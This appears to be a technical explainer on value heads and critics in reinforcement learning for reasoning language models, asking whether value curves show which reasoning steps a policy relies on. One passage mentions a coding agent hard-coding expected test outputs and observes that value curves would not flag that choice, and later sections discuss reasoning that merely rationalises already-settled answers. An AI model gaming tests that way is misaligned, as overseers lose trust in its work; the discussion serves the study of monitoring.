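# Do Value-Head Estimates Reveal Which Reasoning Steps a Policy Relies On?

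## What a value head is and how it is trained

A value head is a small output layer that turns a neural network's internal state into one number, an estimate of the reward still to come. Value heads are used in reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and shifts towards whatever earns more reward. Some language models that write out long reasoning before they answer are trained with a second network, the critic, which usually contains the value head. At every token (a word or part of a word), the critic estimates how likely the answer is to be correct.

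The critic learns to predict the chance of a reward, and it learns this from very coarse data. *S3AC* (Shen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a recipe for training language models with a critic, plots these estimates along a response. The curve rises when the response identifies the candidate values in a problem and again when it determines the requested term, 4/5. The rises mean that the critic predicted a higher chance of reward at those two steps. A reader can easily take them as evidence that the model's answer depended on those steps, which is a broader claim.

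### Writing as a series of decisions

The policy is the language model that writes the reasoning and the answer. Researchers usually treat its writing as a token-level Markov decision process, a formal model of sequential choices. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2025) sets out this model for language models. The state sₜ is the prefix, which consists of the prompt and every token written so far. The action aₜ is the next token, which the policy samples from its probabilities π(aₜ | sₜ). The next state, sₜ₊₁, is always sₜ with that token added to the end.

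When the response ends, an automatic checker compares the final answer with the known one and gives a reward R of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Every earlier token receives 0, so rewards are sparse, and a reasoning step (a sentence or short segment) gets no reward of its own, whether or not it is correct. The return Gₜ is the sum of rewards from position t to the end. Reinforcement learning often shrinks later rewards by a discount factor γ, but training on reasoning generally sets γ to 1, which makes the return at every position equal to R.

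The true value of a prefix is the average return of the policy when it continues from there:

V(sₜ) = E[Gₜ | sₜ] = Pr(R = 1 | sₜ)

With rewards of 0 and 1, this average is the probability of success. If the policy continued from the same prefix a thousand times and reached the right answer in about 700 of those continuations, the true value would be about 0.7. Each continuation is called a rollout. The value depends on the policy, so a stronger model may have a much better chance of success from the same prefix.

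Other reward schemes change what the value head's output means. Shen and colleagues use rewards of −1 and +1, so a success probability p corresponds to a value of 2p − 1, and a value of 0 means even odds. In training on human preferences, the reward is often a score from another network, with a small penalty at each token for drifting from the original model. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), a guide based on a summarisation task, gives an example in which the last token of a completion receives a score of 4.50 and the other tokens receive only these penalties. A value head trained on such rewards estimates a future score, so its output should not be read as a probability.

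The advantage compares one choice with the policy's usual behaviour. Write Q(sₜ, aₜ) for the average return after the policy picks token aₜ and then carries on as normal. Then

A(sₜ, aₜ) = Q(sₜ, aₜ) − V(sₜ)

Since a token only extends the text, Q(sₜ, aₜ) is the value of the longer prefix. The advantage of every token before the last is therefore V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ), the true value change. For the last token, it is R − V(sₜ). Suppose a prefix has a value of 0.6, and the policy is equally likely to continue in two ways, one leading to a value of 0.8 and the other to 0.4. Their advantages are +0.2 and −0.2. Advantages at any prefix average to zero when weighted by the policy's probabilities, because they are measured relative to the policy's average choice. The token advantages in a step add up to the value after the step minus the value before it.

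### How the critic learns

Nobody can look up true values during training, and measuring them with rollouts at every token would take an enormous amount of generation. The critic is a cheaper substitute. In the common design it is a transformer, the same type of network as the policy, which reads the prefix and produces a hidden state hₜ, a long list of numbers. The value head multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results, v(sₜ) = w·hₜ. (Small v stands for the critic's estimate from here on, and capital V for the true value.) Training adjusts the head and usually much of the network beneath it to reduce the squared error

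L = average over all tokens of (v(sₜ) − Gₜ)²

When the only reward comes at the end, the target Gₜ is the same at every position in a response, so every prefix of a correct response has a target of 1 and every prefix of an incorrect response has a target of 0. The true values of those prefixes can differ widely. *TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used rollouts to measure one response in which the success probability fell by 0.992, from nearly 1 to nearly 0, across a single false claim, "The only solution is x=0". The prefixes just before and just after that claim still have the same target in the loss.

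How can a network learn graded probabilities from such data? The answer lies in the averaging. Take a prefix with true value p. Its target is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, so the expected squared error of an estimate v is

p(1 − v)² + (1 − p)v² = (v − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second term does not depend on v, and the first is smallest when v = p, so a critic with enough data at that prefix would converge to the true value. For p = 0.7, an error of 0.21 would remain even then, because no estimate can predict the outcome of a particular response. But a long prefix almost never occurs twice. The critic is trained on one outcome for it, and any more precise estimate has to come from the outcomes of other prefixes that the network represents similarly. The loss has no term that identifies which sentence turned a response from promising to hopeless.

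The critic's target also moves, because each policy update changes how the policy would continue from a given prefix, and so changes the prefix's true value. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, make two critic updates for every policy update so that the critic can keep up. Shen and colleagues likewise train the critic twice on each batch and the policy once, and give the critic five times the policy's learning rate. Both groups also train the critic on finished responses before the main training begins, but critics are often still inaccurate.

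Some implementations replace the plain return with a target that mixes the observed reward with the critic's later estimates, so the targets within one response differ. Hou and colleagues and Shen and colleagues both use the plain return.

### From estimates to credit

The critic exists to improve the policy, most often through proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced for robot simulations and Atari games. PPO lets the policy produce a batch of responses, estimates an advantage Âₜ for each token, and then makes tokens with positive advantages more likely and tokens with negative ones less likely. Let ρₜ be the token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability when the policy wrote it. PPO maximises the average of

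min( ρₜÂₜ , clip(ρₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·Âₜ )

where "clip" holds the ratio inside a narrow band. With ε = 0.2, a token with a positive advantage brings no further gain once it has become 20 per cent more likely. This limits how far one batch can drag the policy. The critic enters the formula only through Âₜ. A policy that has finished training can write its answers without any critic running.

To get from critic estimates to advantages, PPO generally uses generalized advantage estimation (GAE), from Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*. It starts from the change in the estimate at each position, plus any reward that arrives there:

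δₜ = rₜ + γv(sₜ₊₁) − v(sₜ)

The value after the last token counts as zero. GAE then adds up the present change and all later ones, with shrinking weights:

Âₜ = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

The parameter λ, between 0 and 1, controls how much the later part of a response affects the training signal for an earlier token. In an invented example, a response has four steps, each treated as a single action. The final answer is right, so R = 1, and γ is set to 1.

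| Step | Estimate before | Estimate after | Credit at λ = 0 | Credit at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Restates the problem | 0.50 | 0.55 | +0.05 | +0.50 |
| 2. Finds a useful substitution | 0.55 | 0.85 | +0.30 | +0.45 |
| 3. Takes a clumsy detour | 0.85 | 0.80 | −0.05 | +0.15 |
| 4. Gives the answer | 0.80 | none (reward 1) | +0.20 | +0.20 |

At λ = 0, each step's credit is the change in estimated value over that step, and the substitution gets the most. At λ = 1, the intermediate estimates cancel and the credit becomes R − v(sₜ), the final reward minus the estimate before the step. Restating the problem then gets the most credit because the estimate was lowest before that step, and even the detour gets positive credit. If the same response had ended in a wrong answer, the four credits at λ = 1 would have been −0.50, −0.55, −0.85 and −0.80. At λ = 0, only the last credit would have changed,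 from +0.20 to −0.80.

Choosing λ trades noise against bias. At λ = 1, as the 2015 paper shows, errors in the critic do not bias the policy's updates, but each token's credit includes all the random variation in what happened later. At λ = 0 the noise is much lower, but the credit is only as accurate as the critic. Practitioners have moved towards higher values of λ for long reasoning. Hou and colleagues and Shen and colleagues set λ to 1 − 1/(1.5T) for a response of T tokens, which is about 0.99993 for 10,000 tokens. At that setting, a change at the end of the response still affects the first token's credit at roughly half its weight.

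So the credit that trains the policy is usually different from the value change that a reader sees on the curve. But Wang and colleagues point out that at λ = 1, one token's credit minus the next token's credit equals the estimated value change between them. In the table, the substitution's value change is 0.45 − 0.15 = 0.30.

### Separate critics and shared networks

A value head can be attached to the policy's network or to a separate one. According to Kazemnejad and colleagues, a separate critic usually starts as a copy of the policy's initial model, or of a reward model if there is one, with the layer that predicts the next token replaced by a layer with a single output. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early application of PPO to language models, kept the policy and critic parameters fully separate because updates to the value function could otherwise damage the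 pretrained policy early in training. Its policy, critic and reward model were all the same size. Hou and colleagues estimate that a separate critic roughly doubles memory use during training.

When the policy and the value head share a network, no second network is needed. The 2017 PPO paper gives a combined objective for such a network, with the value error as one of its terms. Training on both goals can pull the shared parameters in different directions. *ADAPT* (2026), an industrial navigation system that works from audio and depth readings, avoids this by stopping the gradient at the value head. The head takes the policy's hidden state as input, but the value error trains only the head. *SAPO* (Liang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) instead trains one language model on both goals. It reserves two vocabulary entries that the model never outputs and uses the scaled difference between their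 scores as the value. On two benchmarks of interactive tasks, the method matched the success rate of PPO with a separate critic and needed 15 to 36 per cent less peak memory. However, it gives values only before and after each turn, so it can't show how the value changes from sentence to sentence within a turn.

Published training of reasoning models mostly uses separate critics. Liang and colleagues name four such projects (Open-Reasoner-Zero, VC-PPO, VAPO and the work of Hou and colleagues) and describe their value networks as often the size of the policy. This makes it harder to learn about the policy from the critic. A separate critic reads the same text but computes its own hidden states with its own parameters, even if both networks started as copies of one model. A value head on the policy's network at least uses hidden states that the policy has computed.

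Some critics have no value head. In *Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), the critic keeps its ordinary language output. It writes some reasoning about the partial solution, then rates the chance of success as a whole number from 0 to 10.

### Training without a critic

Many reasoning models never had a critic at all. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which drops the value network for two reasons: it is typically about as large as the policy, and a reward on the last token alone makes it hard to train a critic that is accurate at every token. GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt (64 in the original experiments) and scores each one against the rest:

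Âᵢ = (Rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

If two of eight responses are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right response has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. In the basic version, which rewards only the outcome, every token in a response receives that response's advantage. The key step in a right response therefore gets the same credit as the filler around it, and valid early steps in a wrong response are penalized as much as the mistake that ruined it. REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), a similar method, subtracts the mean reward of the other responses and also gives every token in a response the same advantage. If the responses in a group are all right or all wrong, every advantage is zero.

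Such training produces no value head and no record of estimated progress, but a researcher can still fit a critic to the finished model. Shan and colleagues did something similar when they froze a base model, Qwen3-8B-Base, and trained critics of several sizes to predict its success. A critic trained afterward did not help shape the policy, so its estimates can only describe the policy from outside.

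### Practice in 2026

Critic-free training remains common. Shan and colleagues wrote in the spring that PPO-style methods had become less popular because an accurate critic for a large language model is difficult and expensive to train. In October, Shen and colleagues described critic-free methods as widely used, citing reports on recent models from DeepSeek, Kimi, Xiaomi and others. For its V4 models, which have up to 1.6 trillion parameters, DeepSeek says it trained specialist models partly with GRPO and then merged their abilities into a single model.

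Z.ai trained its earlier GLM models with GRPO but switched to PPO with a critic for GLM-5.2, a leading open model. According to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the tasks had become so long that the team split attempts into pieces, which made group averages awkward. Hou and colleagues, whose method was used in that training, add that GRPO has to wait for the slowest attempt in each group, while a critic lets the policy learn from one attempt at a time. Shen and colleagues have since trained models of up to 397 billion parameters with critics. At that size, their method averaged 87.3 on five benchmarks, compared with 85.1 for a modern variant of GRPO.

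These reports don't cover the closed models of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so they don't show whether those companies use critics. A developer that trained a critic can also publish the policy's weights without it, and an outsider who wants a value curve would then have to train a new critic.

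## What it means for a policy to rely on a step

People can use a critic to explain a response in two different ways. In the first, reading (a), they follow the value estimate along the text and call a step important if the estimate moves there. For example, a reader might take the rises in Shen and colleagues' plot as the decisive moments of the solution. This requires only one estimate for every prefix and no knowledge of what happens inside the critic.

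Reading (b) starts from a single estimate, say 0.80 halfway through a solution, and traces it back to the tokens before it. A researcher might blank out each token in turn and record how far the estimate drops. The resulting scores, called an attribution, describe how the critic arrived at 0.80. If the critic is a separate network, its estimate may depend on the length or layout of the response even if the policy uses neither. Reading (b) therefore explains the critic first, and the policy only if the two networks work alike. Reading (a) looks more direct, because the true value that the critic estimates depends on how the policy continues.

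### The argument in three premises

People who read a value curve this way seldom spell out an argument, but they need one with three premises:

1. The changes in the critic's estimates match the changes in true value.
2. The change in true value at a step measures the step's effect on success.
3. A step's effect on success shows whether the policy relied on it.

If all three premises hold, the policy relied on the steps where the estimate changes and not on the steps where it stays flat. Rollouts can test whether the estimated changes match the true ones. The other two premises would still be open to doubt with a perfect critic, whose estimate equals the true value at every prefix, so it helps to assume such a critic for now.

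Kazemnejad and colleagues come close to that situation, because they measured values with rollouts. On a subset of MATH, a collection of competition problems, they found that most steps had little or no advantage over the step before. They conclude that most steps a model writes "do not affect the chance of it solving the problem". That conclusion needs the second premise, and it doesn't follow for a large class of steps.

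### Faithful or merely convincing

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning process, from its plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. An explanation can have either without the other. For example, a text generator trained on explanations that people wrote will produce plausible accounts of a model's decisions, but nothing guarantees that they match what the model computed. If a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, Jacovi and Goldberg think the worst outcome may be an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful, because the judge would act on it.

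Value curves are often plausible, and they tend to attract attention when they rise at a step that a mathematics teacher would also have underlined. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that this agreement is not evidence of faithfulness, because people who could judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation would already understand the model and not need the explanation. They also argue that tests of faithfulness should not depend on correct answers, because such tests tend to measure what the model should have done instead of what it did. This is a difficulty for value estimates, because the critic is trained only to predict whether the answer will be correct.

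A useful explanation is not necessarily faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when a model's output is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions because the nicer-looking highlights accompany the correct outputs, even though they have nothing to do with the model's reasoning. A good critic can help in a similar way. If its value estimate drops sharply halfway through the reasoning, a reader has good reason to distrust the answer, whether or not the policy used the step where the drop occurs.

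They also warn against classifying explanation methods as simply faithful or unfaithful. Any explanation simplifies, so someone can always find an input on which it fails. They would rather know how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input. For value curves, that means asking which steps the curves misrepresent and in which direction.

### What to compare a step with

A policy relies on a step if changing or removing that step would change the policy's later text or its answer. This definition doesn't specify what replaces the step, but Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) do in *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They take a response with the right answer, replace one step with a faulty version, keep everything before it and have a model generate the rest again. The step's necessity is the probability that the new answer is wrong. A new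 continuation is needed because the old one may repeat results from the original step. They also define sufficiency, for the whole chain of steps, as the probability that inserting the chain would turn a wrong answer into a right one. If the original chain is certain to succeed, their combined score for a step is 1 minus the success rate after the replacement.

The intervention effect follows the same idea but doesn't assume that success is certain. It equals V(S) − V(¬S), where V(S) is the value just after step S and V(¬S) is the value after a different step in the same place.

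A value change compares the step with something else. Pan, Gürtler and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Advantage Estimation*, start from the way medical statisticians define the effect of a treatment, as the outcome with it minus the outcome with another treatment. An agent with many possible actions has no single "other treatment", so they compare each action with what would normally have happened. For any quantity X, the effect of action a in state s is

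E[X | s, a] − E[X | s]

If X is the return, this is the advantage. Pan and colleagues add that they don't need the usual safeguards against hidden common causes, because the agent observes the whole state. Written reasoning meets that condition well. The policy's next token depends on the prefix and a random draw, so no hidden factor can cause both the step and the later success.

The second premise is therefore true in one sense, since a true value change is a causal effect. But the effect is relative to the policy's normal behaviour, which includes the step itself. In an example from Pan and colleagues, an agent moves along a row of states and chooses "up" or "down" at each. Up earns a reward of 1 and down earns 0, and the choices have no influence on later states. Up is always better than down by exactly 1, but its advantage is 1 − π(up), which is 0.01 for an agent that goes up 99 per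 cent of the time.

### Why a likely step barely moves the value

The same thing happens with reasoning steps. Suppose the policy writes step S with probability p, and let V(¬S) be the average value after its other possible steps, in the proportions in which it would write them. The value before the step is an average over everything the policy might do next:

V(before) = p·V(S) + (1 − p)·V(¬S)

Subtracting this from V(S) gives

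V(S) − V(before) = (1 − p)·[V(S) − V(¬S)]

The true value change equals (1 − p) times the intervention effect. Suau (2025) proves this identity for single actions in *Breaking Habits*, and the same algebra holds for a whole step when the only reward comes at the end. Suau considers the factor 1 − p useful in training because it reduces the weight of actions that the agent already takes often. In three small simulated environments, agents that learned from advantages performed better away from their usual paths than agents that learned from action values. When value changes are used to explain a policy, the same factor hides the effect of the steps that the policy writes most reliably, because it shrinks their value changes the most.

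Suppose a policy has to work out 17 × 24. It writes "17 × 20 = 340" with probability 0.98 and then succeeds 81 per cent of the time. Otherwise, it writes a wrong product and succeeds 10 per cent of the time. The value before the step is 0.98 × 0.81 + 0.02 × 0.10, or about 0.796, so even a perfect critic's estimate would rise by only 0.014 after the correct product. The intervention effect is 0.81 − 0.10 = 0.71, about fifty times as large, because success depends heavily on the product.

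If the policy samples the wrong product, the value falls by about 0.70, from 0.796 to 0.10. The policy depends on the product equally in both responses, but the curve shows this dependence only when the product is wrong. In general, if there are only two possible steps, the less likely one gets the larger value change.

The next table keeps the success rates at 81 and 10 per cent and varies only how often the policy gets the product right.

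| Probability of the right product | Value change if right | Value change if wrong | Intervention effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | +0.355 | −0.355 | 0.71 |
| 0.90 | +0.071 | −0.639 | 0.71 |
| 0.98 | +0.014 | −0.696 | 0.71 |
| 0.999 | +0.0007 | −0.709 | 0.71 |

As the policy gets better at arithmetic, its correct products produce smaller changes in the curve, although later steps depend on them as much as before. This probably happens most with routine calculations. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) had a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model rewrite sentences of its own solutions from the same starting point. Rewriting changed the meaning of calculations less often than that of plans or expressions of doubt. Calculations therefore tend to have a high p in the identity.

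A change of 0.014 is also hard to measure. With 100 rollouts from each of the two prefixes, the difference between the success rates has a standard error of about 0.056, four times the change. The intervention effect is large enough to detect, but the policy rarely writes the wrong product needed for the comparison. A hundred fresh samples at this point would contain about two wrong products, and Bogdan and colleagues warn that their estimates become unreliable with fewer than about ten samples that differ in meaning. A researcher could insert a wrong product by hand, but using text that the policy would not have written causes other problems.

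One weakness of the intervention effect is that, unlike the value change, it depends on what counts as "a different step". Suppose the policy uses the exact words "17 × 20 = 340" only 40 per cent of the time, writes the same result in other words 58 per cent of the time, and gets it wrong the remaining 2 per cent. If every other wording counts as a different step, the alternatives succeed about 79 per cent of the time and the intervention effect shrinks from 0.71 to 0.024. The value change is still 0.014. Anyone making a claim about the effect of a step therefore has to specify which sentences count as the same step. Bogdan and colleagues use a program to score how similar each replacement is in meaning to the original sentence, and keep only the replacements that score below a threshold.

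The identity supports half of reading (a). If the true value changes at a step, the intervention effect can't be zero, so replacing the step with what the policy might otherwise have written would change how often it succeeds. By the definition above, the policy relied on that step. The other half, the inference from a flat curve to no reliance, fails whenever p is close to 1. So the rollouts of Kazemnejad and colleagues don't show that most steps have no effect on the chance of success. Some of those steps may have made no difference, but others may have been essential and almost certain to appear. This doesn't undermine their training method, because PPO needs the advantage, which they do measure.

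### Four hard cases

The curve can also be flat at a step the policy relies on when p is far from 1. In some cases, intervening on such a step has little or no effect on success, so the third premise fails.

A policy can rely on a step that only changes one wrong answer to another, but no measure of success can detect that change, because it scores all wrong answers the same. Suppose a policy is working out 17 × 24, which is 408. It writes 17 × 4 = 58, which would lead to 398, then "corrects" 58 to 78 and finishes with 418. A perfect critic's estimate would be near zero both before and after the correction, even though the policy relied on the correction to reach 418 instead of 398.

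*First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) studied what eight reasoning models do after they first reach a candidate answer. Swaps of one wrong answer for another were common enough to be one of its five types of reflection. Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to relying on correct answers applies here, since an explanation should work for a model's mistakes as well as its successes. On a problem that the policy nearly always fails, a perfect critic's curve could stay near zero throughout even if several steps shaped the answer. Bogdan and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the whole distribution of final answers with and without a sentence, so a shift from 398 to 418 counts in full.

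In another case, suppose the policy can compute 17 × 24 by either of two methods, each of which succeeds 80 per cent of the time. It can split 24 into 20 + 4, or work out 17 × 25 and subtract 17. A perfect critic's value estimate would not change at the choice, and the intervention effect on success would be zero for any p. But nearly every number the policy writes afterwards depends on the method. The policy therefore relies on the step for its later text, though perhaps not for its answer.

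That matters little if the reader of the curve only wants to predict the answer to 17 × 24. It matters more when a coding agent can either write a general solution or hard-code the outputs that the tests expect. If both pass the tests equally often, the value stays flat at the sentence where the agent chooses to hard-code, which is the sentence a supervisor would most want to find. Pan and colleagues' formula can account for this choice because X can be any quantity, including whether a certain kind of sentence appears later, but a critic is trained with X fixed as the reward. Bogdan and colleagues come closer to what the supervisor needs by measuring how much one sentence raises or lowers the probability of a later one. In a problem about the digits in a book's page numbers, the plan to count the 4s in the units place raised the probability of the later sentence "Starting with the 4's" by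 0.39.

Reliance is harder to define when the policy can rewrite a deleted step. If "17 × 20 = 340" is deleted, the policy may work out the product two lines later. Suppose it does so 90 per cent of the time and then succeeds at the usual rate of 81 per cent, and otherwise succeeds 10 per cent of the time. The success rate after the deletion is 0.9 × 0.81 + 0.1 × 0.10, or about 0.74. Deleting the sentence therefore lowers the success rate by 0.07, whereas keeping the product out of the whole response would lower it by 0.71. A perfect critic's value estimate would rise by less than 0.07 when the policy writes the sentence, because the estimate beforehand already includes the later chances to write it.

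The policy relied on the product but could easily have done without that particular sentence. To distinguish reliance on content from reliance on a sentence, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, remove a sentence, let the model continue, and remove the content again wherever it reappears. The number of removals needed before the content stops reappearing is the sentence's resilience. They then compare the model's final decisions in responses that include the content and responses that lack it entirely. Key planning sentences had high resilience, and removing their content entirely had large effects. A single deletion or a value curve would have understated their importance.

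Finally, a policy may keep writing after its answer is settled. A perfect critic's estimates would be flat here too, near 1 if the answer is right and near 0 if it is wrong. This time the flat curve is correct, because the policy does not rely on the extra text for its answer. Simply correlating sentences with answers would do worse. Macar and colleagues had a model decide whether to interview job applicants, and when its reasoning included the sentence "Therefore, the answer is no", the model turned the applicant down 99 per cent of the time. Yet the sentence had almost no effect, because the earlier reasoning had already determined the decision.

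A lot of written reasoning seems to be of this kind. Kang and colleagues found that over 90 per cent of reflections merely confirmed the previous candidate answer. The text after the first candidate took up 17 to 48 per cent of the tokens, depending on the model, but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much probability the hidden states of nine models gave to the correct answer at each step. Often that probability had stopped changing while the model went on writing what looked like deliberation. Replacing the text of such steps changed accuracy by −0.002, which is indistinguishable from zero, while replacing neighbouring or random steps did more harm. Like a critic, this measure tracks only the correct answer, so it would not detect that a model had settled on a wrong one.

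The answer may even be settled before the reasoning begins. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) predicted from a model's internal activity whether it would call an external tool, in some cases before it had produced any reasoning tokens. Pushing that activity in the opposite direction flipped the model's behaviour in 7 to 79 per cent of examples, depending on the model and benchmark, and the written reasoning often justified the new choice.

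Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, found similar early signals in five small models on four yes-or-no tasks, and then tested whether the models relied on their written reasoning. They first replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis. The answer changed in at most 20 per cent of cases for 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, which suggests that the models mostly didn't need the reasoning. They also altered the reasoning so that it pointed to the opposite answer. On a task about spotting anachronisms, where written reasoning helped accuracy least, this made every model change its answer more than half the time.

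So the models did not rely on their reasoning when the test was to remove it, but they did when the test was to replace it with a misleading argument. A perfect critic's curve would be nearly flat on such a task, because the critic gives almost no weight to a misleading argument that a model about to answer correctly would seldom write.

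## How critic estimates compare with measured success rates

Researchers test a critic's accuracy by comparing its estimates with success rates measured by rollouts. This takes hundreds of rollouts per prefix, so published comparisons cover samples of responses from fairly small models, mostly on mathematics.

The comparisons give largely consistent results. Estimates from critics trained in the ordinary way often distinguish promising responses from hopeless ones, but they contain very little information about which steps changed the chance of success. The first premise, that estimated changes match true changes, is therefore false for these critics.

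### An audit with 256 rollouts per step

Kazemnejad and colleagues checked the estimates of critics from ordinary PPO training of two policies, RhoMath (1.1 billion parameters) and DeepSeekMath (7 billion), on problems from MATH and from GSM8K, a set of easier school problems. They split each solution into steps, ran 256 rollouts from each step and treated the average reward as the ground truth. Their main results are for DeepSeekMath on MATH.

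An estimate counted as correct if it lay within 0.05 of the ground truth. The share of correct estimates started low and rose gradually to 65 per cent. Noise in the ground truth can't explain all of the remaining 35 per cent. With 256 rollouts the standard error is at most 0.031, so a perfect critic would be counted correct about 89 per cent of the time even at a true value of 0.5, where the noise is greatest. The critic often gave high estimates to prefixes from which the policy almost never succeeded, and low estimates to prefixes from which it nearly always did.

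The test was also fairly easy. Averages of only nine rollouts passed it 70 to 90 per cent of the time, even though such an average is always a multiple of one ninth and so can't come within 0.05 of a true value of 0.5. Most prefixes must therefore have had a true value close to 0 or 1.

Kazemnejad and colleagues also sampled five possible next steps from the same prefix and checked whether the critic gave its highest estimate to the step with the highest measured value. Random picks would be right 20 per cent of the time. The critic's accuracy stayed near that level for most of training and improved only slightly. Some of these choices must have been between steps of nearly equal value, since most steps barely change the success rate, but averaging rollouts still identified the best step with high accuracy.

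This critic could barely rank different steps from the same prefix, so the difference between its estimates for a step and an alternative does not reliably measure the intervention effect. Comparing the two estimates was a possible way to correct for value changes understating the effect of likely steps.

The critic's error grew as the solution went on. The error of the rollout averages shrank, because the outcome becomes more settled later in a solution and fewer rollouts are needed to measure it.

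### What happened when rollouts replaced the critic

Kazemnejad and colleagues then trained policies without a critic, using a method also called VinePPO. The method generates nine extra continuations from each step with the policy and uses their average reward as the value. Every token in a step receives the change in that value as its advantage. On both models and both problem sets, VinePPO achieved higher test accuracy than PPO with a critic and the critic-free methods GRPO and RLOO.

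VinePPO's extra rollouts made each training step up to five times slower for the small model and up to twice as slow for the large one. Even so, the small model matched PPO's best accuracy in a ninth of the training steps and a third of the time. The large model needed about 2.8 times fewer steps and 1.5 times less time. At higher sampling temperatures, which make the policy's text less predictable, VinePPO learned faster, while PPO with a critic stopped learning at the highest setting.

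The comparison between PPO and VinePPO changed both the value estimates and the formula for assigning credit. The PPO runs used λ = 1, so a token's credit was the final reward minus the critic's estimate, while VinePPO credits each step with its own change in value. Kazemnejad and colleagues present the comparison as a clean test of better credit assignment because the two methods shared all their other settings. The experiment shows that accurate step values are useful for training, but some of the gain may come from the different formula.

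Measured value changes sometimes look sensible for individual steps. In one published example, the problem gives f(x) = 2x − 3 and g(f(x)) = 5 − 4x and asks for g(4). The policy wrote that it should find f(x) when x = 4, although it needed the x for which f(x) = 4. That step had an advantage of −0.6, and the final answer was wrong. In another example, the policy had to write (4 + 3c)/7 + 2 as a single fraction, and two consecutive steps, both routine and correct, had advantages of −0.3 and +0.4. Kazemnejad and colleagues comment that these steps were neither meaningfully wrong nor insightful. The changes may be real, since a harmless line can make a policy more likely to fail. But a single estimate that was too low by chance, at the prefix between the two steps, would produce the same fall and rise. Even when values are measured from rollouts, interpreting a single step therefore requires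 many rollouts.

### How a good overall fit can hide useless step estimates

By the usual summary measure, the critics in this audit had learned well. Their explained variance was between 0.7 and 0.9, and Kazemnejad and colleagues cite this as evidence that PPO's problems did not come from undertrained critics. They define it as

EV = 1 − Σ(V − v)² / Σ(V − V̄)²

where V is the measured value of a prefix, v is the critic's estimate and V̄ is the average of all the measured values. A perfect critic scores 1, and a critic that always outputs V̄ scores 0. The sums pool prefixes from different problems. A critic can therefore score well by learning which problems are easy and which are hard, without learning anything about steps.

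Suppose the true value averages 0.9 on half the prompts and 0.1 on the other half. Within each solution, it is 0.05 above the prompt's average at half the prefixes and 0.05 below it at the other half. The variance of the true values is then 0.1625, of which 0.4² = 0.16 comes from differences between prompts and 0.05² = 0.0025 from shifts within solutions. A critic that outputs only the prompt's average at every position explains 0.16/0.1625, or about 98 per cent, of that variance, even though its estimates stay constant throughout each solution.

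| Measure | Perfect critic | Critic that outputs the prompt's average |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance of true values | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Explained variance of sampled outcomes | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Estimates within 0.05 of the true value | 100% | 100% |
| Value changes with the right direction | 100% | none |
| Choice of the best next step | always right | chance |

The second row matters because not all researchers define explained variance the same way. *Privy to the Foil* (Liang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compares the critic's estimates with its training targets, which in their runs are the final rewards of the sampled responses. Those rewards depend partly on luck, so in the invented example a perfect critic would score only 0.65 on this version, and the critic with no information about steps would score 0.64. The paper's formula also uses the variance of the errors, not their average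 size, so overestimating every value by the same amount would not lower a critic's score.

Liang and colleagues report scores of 0.446 and 0.564 for ordinary PPO critics on two models. These can't be compared directly with the much higher scores of 0.7 to 0.9 in the VinePPO audit. Neither set of scores separates how well the critics distinguish between problems from how well they distinguish between steps.

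Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO*, make that separation by splitting the critic's mean squared error into the error in its average estimate for each response and the error in how its estimates vary around that average. In the invented example, the error in the averages is zero, so the entire error of 0.0025 is in the variation within responses. An explained variance of 0.8 on real data leaves a fifth of the variance unexplained, and that fifth could include all of the variation between steps.

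Some evidence suggests that real critics behave like the invented one. Li and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B-Base, with PPO and measured values at 19 points in each of 64 responses, using between 128 and 256 rollouts per point. Many of the measured values changed sharply between neighbouring points, but the critic's estimates barely changed. As training went on, the critic's average estimate became better at separating right responses from wrong ones, while a smaller share of the variation in its estimates came from within responses.

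Li and colleagues call this value flattening. The individual curves they print come from responses chosen for large measured changes, so the curves can't show how common the problem is. The comparison across many neighbouring points is better evidence.

### A second audit with 256 rollouts

Liang and colleagues also ran 256 rollouts per prefix, on Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. As in the VinePPO audit, the ordinary critic's error generally increased along the response. Its mean squared error reached about 0.15 at the last position they checked, or a typical error of 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1.

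Even so, the critic had learned something about whole responses. By the last position, it gave a prefix from a successful response a higher estimate than one from a failed response 78 per cent of the time. It was much worse at identifying the best prefix among different attempts at the same problem, with an accuracy of about 15 per cent after a correction for chance.

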